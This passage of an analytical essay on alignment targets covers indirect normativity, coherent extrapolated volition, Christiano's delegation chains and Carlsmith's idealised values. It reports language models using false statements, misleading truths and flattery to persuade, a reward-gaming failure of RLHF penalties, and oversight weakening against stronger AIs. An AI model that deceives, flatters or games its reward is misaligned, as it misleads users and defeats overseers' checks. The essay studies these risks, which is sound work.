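*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade someone, sometimes of a wrong answer. The language models made false statements in 51 per cent of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37 per cent. Persuaders misled without also lying in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But in an analysis that controlled for the other tactics, only flattery and misleading statements still predicted success. These are correlations, and judges often disagreed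 about which statements were misleading, but the results suggest that an adviser who never said anything false could still be quite persuasive.

All of these experiments measured errors about checkable facts. Some errors came from weighing evidence badly, as when Jain and colleagues' raters followed a wrong verdict despite having the evidence in front of them. But the raters were judging whether a sentence was accurate, not whether what it described was good. Measuring J directly would require knowing how good each outcome really was, and there are no established answers to check against. Schwitzgebel and Cushman avoided this problem by testing for inconsistency. They found that philosophers judged the same deaths differently when the wording changed, even though nobody had searched for the wording that would sway them most.

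### Precautions and their costs

The most direct precaution is to search less hard. Armstrong suggested picking at random among futures that people find acceptable, and one of his readers suggested taking the first acceptable one. Suppose one future in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a marketing world. A search of a hundred million futures would turn up about a hundred acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a marketing world. However, nobody knows the real proportions. A random future that meets a low standard may also be poor in ways the standard doesn't cover.

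Armstrong also suggested limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future would give about 33 million possibilities, which he thought few enough to make a marketing world unlikely. With errors as heavy-tailed as those in the table, even a thousand possibilities would be too many. He added that no option may be an AI that tries to get the highest rating, because it could carry out the dangerous search after people chose it.

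Developers who use RLHF already limit the search in a way, by penalising a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can behave as before almost all the time but very rarely produce something with an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero.

Capping the reward prevents this, but it also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. With capped rewards, it would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. If the cap is low, even a moderately attractive future would reach it, and people would then have no way to prefer a wonderful future to a pleasant one.

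People could also reject any future that is too unfamiliar. This would probably prevent many of the largest judgment errors, because people have had little practice at judging such futures. It would also exclude the future in which the man with motor neurone disease might have danced at his daughter's wedding. It would still allow the future full of family reunions, because everything in that future is familiar.

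Another precaution is to have a second AI look for the questions whose honest answers would lower the plan's rating most. This should work well against siren worlds, because the overseers no longer need to think of the questions themselves. It might also correct some errors of judgment, for example by making the overseers consider one of the separated families year by year.

Such questioning has limits. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a model's answers can steer which questions a person asks next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four kinds of oversight game in which oversight succeeded less often as the AI under examination became stronger. Hard enough questioning could also make a good future sound unbearable. For example, an honest description of everyone who will die on the roads next year would make almost any country's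 future sound that way. Overseers would then mistakenly reject good futures.

Asking several people to rate each future would help if they made different errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individuals judged 75.1 per cent of the full set of sentences correctly, while the majority verdict was right on 80.6 per cent. More raters would not help much with shared errors, such as those that would arise if nearly everyone is moved by reunions. Suppose that half the variance of J in the model above comes from errors that everyone shares. With no missing facts, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the expected true value only from 3.4 to 4.86/√1.5, or about 4.0.

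Finally, people could choose only futures that they can reverse. A town might try a plan for five years and then decide whether to continue, so people who had lived with the results would make part of the judgment. If the plan was a mistake, the town would live with it for five years instead of permanently. But reversible plans are a small part of what people might want, and some that look reversible are not. For example, a city that closed the clinic after a year's trial could not restore Ruth's body.

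## Asking what people would conclude under ideal reflection

Nobody can undo a visit to the clinic, so people would want to judge it well the first time. If they cannot do that as they are, they could ask what they would conclude with more knowledge, more time and clearer heads. That conclusion is their idealised reflection. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed defining a good future as one that people would judge good after reflecting in this way.

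This approach is close to the full-information theory of what was good for Ruth, but it covers whole futures and gives the judges time to argue. It can also be used to set an AI's goal. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics, because human values are complex and hard to specify.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. Designers describe a process that would discover what is good, rather than what is good itself, and the AI aims at whatever the process would find. Bostrom was using the term by 2012 and devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the idea. He argued that people's moral beliefs have been badly wrong before and probably still are, so a powerful AI that acted on today's beliefs could make their mistakes permanent. The strategy also covers telling an AI to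 do whatever is morally right. That instruction would be empty if there were no moral facts, but people's own reflection might still give the AI something to aim at.

### Extrapolating everyone

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

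Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want after certain changes. Yudkowsky's AI would start from a detailed model of Fred's mind and predict what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. Yudkowsky includes other people because he doesn't want to extrapolate what Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

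Fred's wish to be a better person can override his decisions. In another example, Fred plans to kill a man called Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he in fact hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

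Yudkowsky lists several ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict which of several things Fred would want. "Muddle" means that his wishes conflict, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI would work out what everyone alive would want under ideal reflection, and act where those wishes cohere. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying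 cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the main restriction that the AI acts only to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

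Yudkowsky revised the plan while writing it and came to think of it as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want to replace it with. He then decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in it, because if the first procedure required compromise, people who wanted to drop that requirement would have to compromise on that too.

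The proposal assumes that people's wishes already include the standards they would use to correct themselves, and that enough people share those standards. It also assumes that an AI could predict how people's minds would develop, and that programmers could write a first procedure good enough to improve itself. Yudkowsky accepts that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, but he thinks this would be fine as long as people ended up in a nice place to live.

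### One person with an unlimited computer

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue. He did not extrapolate everyone. He described one person and a good place for her to think, in roughly these steps:

1. Researchers record in detail how a real person responds to what she sees and hears. They define her mathematically as the simplest program that would have given the same responses.
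2. They define an imaginary environment for this program to live in, which includes a computer with no limit on its speed or memory.
3. She deliberates for as long as she likes. She can use the computer to find a simulation of Earth, bring in other people, and build a whole society to help her think.
4. When she is ready, she writes down a utility function that covers every possible outcome.
5. The AI tries to bring about outcomes that score well.

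The AI can act on its best guess about what she would write, without anyone running the deliberation. Her answer is a fixed mathematical fact, like a digit of π that nobody has calculated. The AI might be unsure what she would say about alien reefs but nearly certain that she would not want everyone to die.

Christiano's proposal depends heavily on the person chosen. She has to be decent and sensible, and to stay that way through far more thinking than anyone has ever done. She also decides whom to invite and how they should argue. The proposal also assumes that a program that matches her recorded responses would match her in an environment she has never been in. The human simulator and the direct translator raised a similar problem because they gave the same answers in training and different ones elsewhere. Christiano has suggested that it helps that minds are fragile, because a slightly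 wrong model of her would soon contradict the records and be ruled out. But the records would cover only ordinary days, so they couldn't show how she would think after ten thousand years.

Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously do terrible things. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. In the 2021 report on ELK, he and his colleagues replaced the imaginary environment with a chain of real people in the near future.

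### Would reflection approve of the clinic?

Suppose the overseers want to know what Ruth would think of the clinic after idealised reflection. She would have to consider the patient whose brain cells are gradually replaced, now with tiny devices. He notices nothing and never seems to die, which suggests that a person is a pattern that can move to new material. She would also have to consider the woman who is still alive after the scanner copies her. That woman would hardly let the clinic kill her just because her copy was doing well, which suggests that the copy is someone else.

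Ruth would hear both arguments eventually, but the order might still matter because she would judge the second by what she concluded from the first. If she hears about the patient first and decides that people are patterns, the scanner may seem to show only that one person can continue twice. If she hears about the scanner first and decides that a person is a living brain, she may think that the patient died slowly without noticing.

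A toy model shows how much this could matter. Ruth starts with one point in favour of the clinic and one against. Each new argument adds a point to one side, and the chance that it goes to a given side equals that side's share of the points so far. This model is called a Pólya urn. As the arguments add up, the share in favour settles, and after several thousand, one more makes almost no difference. But the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so Ruth would end up with a stable opinion that she had reached by chance. If the first three arguments all favoured the clinic, the chance that she would end up mostly in favour would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. If all three went the other way, it would be about 6 per cent.

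Real reflection is probably better than this. People can return to an argument they dismissed and can notice that the order of the arguments influenced them, although the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied did not correct for it well. But even if no further argument would change Ruth's conclusion, she might have reached a different one that was equally stable.

The result may also depend on who reflects. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate everyone alive, but the clinic makes it unclear who is alive. Suppose 60,000 of a city's 100,000 people have gone to the clinic. If their copies count, most of the people the AI extrapolates live in computers and probably approve of living there. If the copies don't count, the AI extrapolates only people who stayed away. To choose whom to include, the designers would have to decide whether copies are people, which is much of what the city wanted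 to find out. If copies count, someone could also change the result by running a million more of them overnight.

Bostrom pointed out that designers would have to decide whether the process should include embryos or people with severe dementia, and that including only humans might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. Yudkowsky suggested starting with the humans who exist now and letting their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees. That majority could also decide whether to admit copies, but none of its members would ever have been a copy.

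The answer could also depend on when the reflection stops. The person in Christiano's imaginary environment is a program in a virtual world. After a week there, she might still think about the clinic as a woman with a body would. But after a thousand years, she would clearly remember only life in a computer, and asking her about the clinic would be rather like asking Ruth's copy.

Yudkowsky relies partly on regret to identify mistakes. Fred would regret choosing the empty box, so his volition is to choose the other one. But regret would give no warning about the clinic, because the copy would be glad that Ruth went, and Ruth, if she had died, could not regret it.

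If people still disagreed after all this, Yudkowsky's AI would leave their options open, which presumably means letting each person decide whether to go. This policy isn't neutral, though it seems sensible. If the copies are not the people who went in, an open clinic kills its customers, and people who believe this would want it shut. Yudkowsky also didn't expect agreement to be reassuring. He suggested that a future that would shock people today might be one where "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not".

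### Choosing among idealisations

A defender might call these practical details and say the designers should simply pick the best form of reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks what could make one form the best. He examines the view, previously roughly his own best guess, that things are valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value them.

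The problem is the word "because". On the view Carlsmith examines, the truth about the clinic does not exist until the idealisation process produces it. The designers therefore can't choose the process most likely to find that truth, as they could if it existed already. They also can't check whether the process has kept Ruth's real values, because her real values are whatever comes out at the end. They could read a simple robot's goal in its code and would hardly need to idealise it, but people are too jumbled for that.

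Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. He says this is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and cannot explain further. He adds that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious, or his values may have become alien. Carlsmith would agree with him after going through the same process, but that doesn't prove much, because someone who read a novel that turned its readers into egoists would also approve of egoism afterwards.

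Carlsmith first considers whether the facts could give one process authority over the others. Full information is the obvious candidate, but someone who has it may still want two incompatible things for their own sake. If some knowledge of the world cannot tell her which to give up, he sees no reason why complete knowledge would. The designers could also require that she be calm or have a vivid imagination, but those requirements involve values of their own. Ruth might think differently about death on a calm afternoon than on a frightened night, and nothing in the facts makes the afternoon the right time to ask.

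Ruth's present opinions about how to reflect might decide which kind of reflection counts as ideal. But she could be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the clinic. Those opinions would also be impossible to correct, because they would set the standard for correcting everything else. A person who is happy to read the egoist novel may be making a mistake about how to reflect, and most people would want to be able to say so.

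The remaining possibility is to use the process she would choose if she had already reflected well. This is circular, and Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, because someone could brainwash her into approving of the brainwashing. Petersen (2020) raises a related problem in *Machines learning values*. An AI that learns its goals seems to need some further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another.

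Any stopping point looks arbitrary for similar reasons. Carlsmith wonders why the standard should be what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, rather than a hundred copies, or a billion years. The designers of Ruth's reflection might try to be fair by averaging over every order in which she could hear the arguments. In the urn model, that average is exactly one half, so averaging would give her no answer.

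### Using reflection without a final standard

Defenders can accept much of this. Carlsmith himself points out that many useful ideas are vague. Some people are bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. Idealised versions of him might want different incomprehensible things, but hardly any would devote the universe to eating bricks. If nearly all of them would reject a future, he has a good reason to avoid it, even if they could never agree on the best one.

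This seems to be the best reply. It fits Yudkowsky's idea that it should be easier for extrapolated people to stop something than to start it, and it would let the overseers rule out many bad futures. It would not help them judge the clinic if plausible forms of reflection lead to different conclusions about it.

Christiano, commenting on the essay, agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of goodness but thought it useful as a rule of thumb. People who are busy preventing a catastrophe can imagine a version of themselves without that danger, and may trust that version more, including to decide what to improve next. He added that even these simple choices involve value judgments, and that people face the hard questions again once they have fixed the obvious problems.

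People's values might also constrain the result more than Carlsmith fears. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others. An AI could then infer values that people have never shown in their behaviour. If Ruth wants to keep her body mainly so that she can go on playing the piano, an AI that knew about the piano could predict much of what she would say about the clinic. But if two of her basic values conflicted, the AI would need to know more than how her other values derive from them.

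The philosopher Dale Dorsey instead argues that subjectivism itself requires some idealisation, though not the kind most subjectivists use. If he is right, designers who accept subjectivism have a principled reason to prefer one form of idealisation.

Moral realists have a simpler answer. If there are moral facts, reflection is a way of finding them, and designers could favour habits of thought that have worked in subjects where people can check the results. But then approval under ideal reflection is only evidence that a future is good, and can no longer serve as the definition of a good future.

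Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers. A friend was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. That is probably right, but it means someone in the present still has to decide which advice to take.

### Would people agree in the end?

The choice between idealisations would matter much less if they all led to the same conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should not count on this. It asks whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought that even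 a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so.

Almost everyone agrees that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought argues that these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want hospitals. But if they could design lives from scratch, the believer in pleasure might aim for endless, featureless bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

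People may also agree because they have not reflected for very long. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart. Forethought describes reflection as at least partly a random walk. New technology could make people diverge even more, because some would stay human while others uploaded themselves and then modified their minds in many different ways. They might also take advice from AIs with different training and personalities.

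Moral progress does not reassure Forethought much either. We naturally think modern values are an improvement, since we judge by them. And some of the progress happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain about how people use them.

Forethought sees some force in the objection that AI could bring people's moral views closer together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do it at all. Better thinkers might settle questions that have defeated us. Many moral disagreements are also partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences, and an honest AI could resolve that kind of disagreement. But people with different starting values and different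 ways of reflecting could still reach very different conclusions without making any mistake of fact or logic.

The comparison with walking also assumes level ground. Someone who takes *n* random one-metre steps back and forth along a line will typically end up √*n* metres from where she started, or 10 metres after 100 steps and 100 metres after 10,000. If the ground instead slopes down to a well, so that she slides a tenth of the way back towards it before each step, her typical distance from the well will settle at about 2.3 metres, or 1/√(1 − 0.9²), however long she walks.

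In mathematics, good arguments lead people who start with very different opinions to accept the same proofs. Nobody knows whether good arguments would bring people together like this in ethics. Philosophers' views barely changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, but eleven years is very little time for reflection. People could also converge on a wrong answer. Forethought mentions that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their agreement with other Americans is poor evidence that either group discovered a moral truth.

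How much agreement people need depends on what they hope to achieve. Forethought argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, so even small moral disagreements could lose much of it. Someone who rejects that premise can accept much less agreement. MacAskill accepts the premise and estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is between 5 and 10 per cent of what it might be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent. He and Forethought now place more hope in partial agreement followed by trade, such as dividing the forty planets between reefs and settlers.

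### Predicting a deliberation

An honest AI would make all these proposals easier to use. Once people have decided who deliberates, which arguments they hear and when they stop, the AI can try to predict the conclusion. The overseers could ask how often Ruth would approve of the clinic if she heard the arguments in a thousand different orders. If she would approve in 990 of them, they need not worry much about the order, but if she would approve in only 480, they should not rely on the verdict she reaches after any one order. They could also ask whether the deliberators had lied to each other, or whether one of them had gone mad.

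An honest forecast might still be wrong, because the AI's beliefs about how a thousand-year argument would end could be little better than guesses. The overseers could ask for a probability instead of a verdict, but they couldn't wait a thousand years to check whether the AI was good at such forecasts.

Honest answers could also help with a safeguard that Yudkowsky considered, in which a "Last Judge" would look at the predicted result before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about this because the judge might reject a better world out of prejudice. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been disgusted by interracial marriage. With an honest AI, the judge could ask how people had come to accept whatever shocked him. He could often distinguish people who had been persuaded by an argument from people who had been drugged, but he would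 still need to decide whether the argument was good.

The forecasts could also conflict. Suppose the AI predicts that Ruth would reject the clinic after thinking for a year in her own house, but would accept it after a thousand years in Christiano's imaginary environment. Both predictions may be correct. The overseers might trust the later Ruth because she has heard more arguments, or the earlier one because she is more like the woman who has to decide. Asking the AI which of the two Ruth herself would want them to trust wouldn't settle the matter, because they would first have to specify which Ruth they meant.

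## Leaving the judgment to a chain of future people

The overseers could avoid choosing between the two Ruths by letting the present Ruth choose who judges next. Christiano and colleagues proposed something like this in their 2021 report. A person judges only the coming day and leaves every harder question to a delegate, usually herself a day later. The delegate judges the day after that and passes on the rest. After enough days, the chain may reach people wise enough to judge alien reefs and copied minds.

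The proposal is meant to work with narrow elicitation alone. Each delegate asks the AI questions she already understands, such as whether she ate, whether she slept and whether anyone hurt her, and nobody asks it whether a future is good.

### One day at a time

Write H₀ for the person using the AI now. The AI is considering many possible worlds, which differ in what it does next, and most of them contain people to whom H₀ could delegate. The procedure has four steps:

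1. H₀ asks what would happen to each candidate over the next 24 hours, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. This is H₁.
2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick if she could ask the same kind of question. This is H₂.
3. The AI continues in the same way to H₃, H₄ and so on, until it reaches a last delegate, Hₙ.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts Hₙ would like best.

Let T(H, P) be how much H trusts person P, and V(H, *a*) how much H likes the result of action *a*. Then

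Hₜ₊₁ = the person P with the highest T(Hₜ, P)

chosen action = the action *a* with the highest V(Hₙ, *a*)

Only the first step involves a conversation with a real person. The AI predicts the rest.

Suppose Nora, who has a weak heart, lives alone. On Monday evening her AI can lock the front door for the night or leave it unlocked. A courier is due at midnight to leave her heart tablets in the hall, and she has enough of the old ones to last until Tuesday. The AI forecasts how she will be on the next two evenings:

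| Monday night | Nora on Tuesday | Nora on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | Slept well, feels fine | Dizzy, has no tablets |
| Door unlocked | Slept badly after a drunk stranger wandered in | Feels fine, has her tablets |

Monday's Nora looks one day ahead and picks the Tuesday Nora who slept well. The AI then predicts what that Nora would want for Wednesday. She can choose from all the worlds the AI is considering, including those where the door stayed unlocked, so she picks the Nora who has her tablets. If the chain ended there, the AI would leave the door unlocked, although Monday's Nora wanted it locked. A sensible AI would also consider locking the door and opening it for the courier, which every Nora in the table would prefer.

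The second person in the chain therefore corrects a mistake that the first could not see. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to use such corrections. A delegate who finds that she has nothing to eat tonight will wish the AI had done something different the week before, and the AI should learn that before that week comes. They warn that this makes the procedure much more complicated. The AI has to answer questions about days that will never come, and it is unclear whether people can reasonably ask that of it.

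Nora doesn't have to choose her own future self. She might choose her daughter if she were about to die, or a friend if she thought the friend was wiser. A family or a company could take her place. She could also delegate to a machine, or have two AIs debate whom she should trust, provided their claims rested on honest answers about what would happen.

Delegation depends on trust, so Ruth could name her copy as a delegate as long as she thought it would judge well, without deciding whether the copy would be her. But it would be an odd judge of the clinic, since the AI has already told Ruth that the copy will be glad she went.

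In practice the AI cannot predict exactly how Tuesday will go, so it can only assign probabilities to different possible Tuesdays. Nora would then choose between probability distributions, and someone from a Tuesday drawn at random from the distribution she chose would make the next choice. Christiano and colleagues say this raises awkward questions about how to combine the opinions of people from different possible Tuesdays, but they expect to resolve them.

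Delegating to a spread of people may be safer than delegating to one. If Nora searches a million possible Tuesdays for the self she trusts most, she may find one who only seems wise, just as a buyer who searches 500 houses may find the one with hidden damp. Christiano and colleagues briefly cite this danger as a reason to delegate to a spread of people when the person one picks is "unusually likely to choose badly". Nora could accept any Tuesday on which she is safe, fed and rested, instead of searching for the best.

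### What the AI has to know about distant people

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that the proposal needs:

- It is fairly easy for the AI to keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile provides the basics by today's moral standards. Providing those basics must also be compatible with gathering resources.
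- The AI can reason about what people want and what they will say, at a level at least as complex as the reasoning in the 2021 report.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason at that level too.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to predict in any detail what people will value centuries from now. A mother who saves money for her newborn son doesn't know whether he will want to study music or open a bakery, but she can be fairly sure that he will want to be alive, healthy and not in debt. Similarly, the AI can predict that distant delegates will be unhappy if someone else has taken control of everything they might have used. It can keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use that influence.

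The AI needs to plan this far ahead only if a rival AI can influence the distant future. If none can, Christiano and colleagues are content for theirs to focus on the near term. If a hostile AI can, it must already be able to reason about gathering resources for later copies of itself, which will gather more for the copies after them. An AI that works for a chain of delegates must solve much the same problem. Its only extra task is to understand what people mean by being safe and how they want to change.

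This explains why the proposal requires less foresight than it first seems to. However, it relies heavily on the first two assumptions, which Christiano has elsewhere called "strategy stealing". The idea is that if a plan would give a hostile AI lasting influence, an AI on our side could use the same plan for us. But an AI that protects the people who drink from a river can't copy a hostile AI that poisons it to build a factory more cheaply. If such shortcuts bring a large advantage, people may have to choose between safety now and influence later.

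Other people may also have AIs working for them. If the AIs of Nora's neighbours gather influence for their own chains of delegates, they may compete with hers even though none of the AIs is hostile. Christiano and colleagues think their discussion applies almost unchanged to an AI that acts for a group, but the group would still have to agree on a delegate.

### Why real people replaced the imaginary judge

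Christiano's 2012 proposal relied on one person thinking for as long as she liked in an imaginary environment. In the comments on the 2021 report, a critic of that proposal asked what the new version was meant to fix.

Christiano answered that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about the earlier version's abstract definition of a goal. He also worried, to a lesser degree, that the people in the imaginary environment would be so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions. In the new version, the delegates live in the real world with an AI to protect them, and questions about them should be easy for a capable AI. The delegates can still choose to hand a question to an imaginary deliberation.

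He also wanted to find out what people would need from ELK. The new version uses the kind of answer a realistic solution might provide, whereas the old one depended on mathematical facts far too complex for people to work out directly.

The commenter doubted that the new questions would be so easy. Each delegate chooses from what is possible, so the chain may lead to someone in a world to which the AI assigns an extremely low probability. An AI can gain power by predicting probable worlds, and it may be bad at predicting the others. Christiano replied that he imagined delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, and was "scared about very alien humans" partly because an AI would find it hard to reason about them. This restriction seems sensible, but it means that Nora can't just choose the person she trusts most, and that somebody has to decide how unusual a delegate may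 be.

The commenter also asked how the AI could consult the last delegate. A woman living two centuries from now will be thinking about her own job and children, not about Nora's front door. The AI could predict what a copy of her would say if someone put it in a virtual room and explained the situation, but that copy would again be a judge who knows she is not in the real world.

Christiano proposed asking her only what she wants for her own future, much as she would instruct her own AI. Suppose she wants to build a hospital, and her AI will have the means to build it after one choice today but not after another. The present AI can then prefer the first choice, although she has not judged it and has never heard of Nora. Ideally, none of the delegates could tell that an AI was using their wishes to define its goal.

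Christiano himself then raised the difficulty that people who become wiser may realise something in their past was bad, but not want to say so. Suppose the AI's carelessness lets a river flood a town, and forty people drown. A nurse meets her future husband in the emergency shelter. Thirty years later, their daughter knows that the AI could have prevented the flood, and that she would never have been born if it had. If she thinks her answer might make the AI choose a different past, she may say she is happy with what it did.

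An honest AI could predict both a delegate's answer and her reason for it, but the procedure relies on her answer. If many delegates look for signs that a future is their own and prefer it because of them, the AI no longer has much incentive to serve them well, because people in badly managed futures will approve of those futures too. Christiano wrote that it was "not really clear how to handle that", though he thought many other ways of defining values would have even worse versions of the problem.

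### Small errors over ten years

Even delegates who answer sincerely can make mistakes. Nora might hand over to a self who is slightly less willing to listen to criticism, and that self might choose one who listens even less. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each day of an error that nobody ever corrects. A ten-year chain has about 3,652 links, so the chance that it contains no such error is

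0.999³⁶⁵² ≈ 0.026

About 2.6 per cent of chains would remain intact. To keep 90 per cent intact, the daily chance of an error would have to be about 1 in 35,000.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the chain off course. They call this risk "essentially inevitable" because people already run it. Nora decides every day what to read and whom to see, and these decisions affect who she will be tomorrow. Anyone who hopes to be wiser in ten years relies on what the report calls a "bucket brigade" of selves. In a later discussion, Christiano described the process as "definitely a bit scary" but not really worse than what people already face when they plan their next year.

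This is a good answer to the objection that delegation creates the risk. It is less reassuring about the size of the risk, since ten years alongside powerful AI could change people far more than ten ordinary years. In the same discussion, Christiano said that even without worries about AI alignment, he did not have much confidence that people would become the kind of people they would want to defer to. He hoped that AI would at least let them take it slowly.

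The figure of 2.6 per cent also depends on everyone running the same risk. Suppose half of people never make such errors, and the other half have a 0.2 per cent chance of making one each day. The average daily risk is still 0.1 per cent, but now about half the chains survive ten years. If people could identify the careful half, they could delegate to them.

Correction makes a larger difference. Suppose again that a chain goes wrong with probability 0.1 per cent a day, but that once it has gone wrong, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone notices and puts it right. In the long run, the share of chains on course at any time is

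0.01 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

The figure stays at about 91 per cent no matter how long the chains continue. A friend who tells Nora that she has stopped listening may therefore help her more than a small improvement in her daily judgment would.

But some errors remove the means of correcting them. Nora might stop seeing the friend, for example. If each day brings a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that nobody can ever correct, about 96 per cent of chains will avoid one for ten years, 69 per cent for a century and 2.6 per cent for a thousand years.

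Better records might help. *AGI and lock in* observes that information was inevitably corrupted when people had to pass it down from generation to generation. Writing reduced this problem, and with AGI, people could go further by preserving whole minds and asking them about later choices. In fifty years, a computer emulation of Nora as she was on Monday could inspect the chain and object to where it had gone.

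If the emulation had a veto, though, it might block good changes out of prejudice, as Yudkowsky's Last Judge might. If it could only advise, a delegate who had already stopped listening to criticism could ignore it.

Drift probably matters less for what the AI does today than these figures suggest. A delegate who has become vain and stubborn will still want food, safety and some control over her life, so for now most chains that have gone wrong will give the AI the same instructions as chains that haven't. The errors will matter when people use the influence the AI has been saving for them.

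### When it is unclear whether people are well

Christiano and colleagues give another reason to think that ordinary questions are enough. They argue that if the world is going in a good direction, judging whether people are safe does not involve borderline cases or unfamiliar concepts. Once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never has to answer unclear cases correctly.

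Over a single day, this is nearly always true. If Nora asks whether she will be alive on Tuesday and the AI answers that it depends on what she means by "alive", she should choose a plan that leaves her clearly alive. There are exceptions even now. When hospitals began using ventilators, the machines saved lives, but they also led to the first patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had died, and it was unclear whether those patients were alive.

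Enhancements that people choose for themselves could produce many more exceptions. Suppose Nora's grandson Tom is a violinist who gets an implant that cures his stage fright. It works well, and a few years later he gets another that lets him share memories with the rest of his quartet. After thirty years of small improvements, the four finish one another's thoughts and cannot say which of them had an idea first. If someone had shown this future to Tom at twenty, he might not have known whether the person in it was happy, or even whether it was one person.

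According to the claim about borderline cases, something has gone wrong, and perhaps it has. But Tom had honest answers before every operation and was pleased with every result, so he may have grown into a life he couldn't have understood at twenty. The chain is designed to allow such growth, since each Tom judges only a small change, and from a position close to it. However, gradual corruption would also consist of small changes that each Tom approved, and no step requires anyone to compare the first Tom with the last.

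Tom could avoid the problem by refusing the implants, but problems caused by other people's decisions are harder to avoid. Suppose a company in another country runs ten million newly designed minds on its computers, and nobody can tell whether they feel anything. Nora has eaten, slept and taken her tablets, so Tuesday has gone well by her standards, whether or not those minds feel anything.

If the claim covers only human beings, the world may count as going well while ten million minds suffer. If it covers everyone, the world went wrong when the company switched the minds on, and people now face the sort of unclear case they were supposed to avoid. Switching the minds off may be mass killing, or it may harm no one. Leaving them on while philosophers think it over could mean years of suffering.

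A court could order the company to save the state of every mind and pause the computers. If the minds feel nothing, little is lost except money. If they feel something, the pause may be like a dreamless sleep, provided that somebody eventually wakes them. This would leave the harder question to later people, but the court would still have to decide that stopping a mind in the middle of its life is acceptable, and it might have to do so despite ten million requests not to.

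Christiano and colleagues' claim is therefore good advice for a cautious person planning her next day, but it is much less plausible as a description of every good future, especially if many people are free to change themselves or create others.

### Choices that cannot wait

Leaving hard questions to later people also requires that those people still have a choice. *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in as some feature of the world, typically a harmful part of human culture, becoming stable for centuries or longer. In the drift example, lock-in would correspond to an error that nobody can correct.

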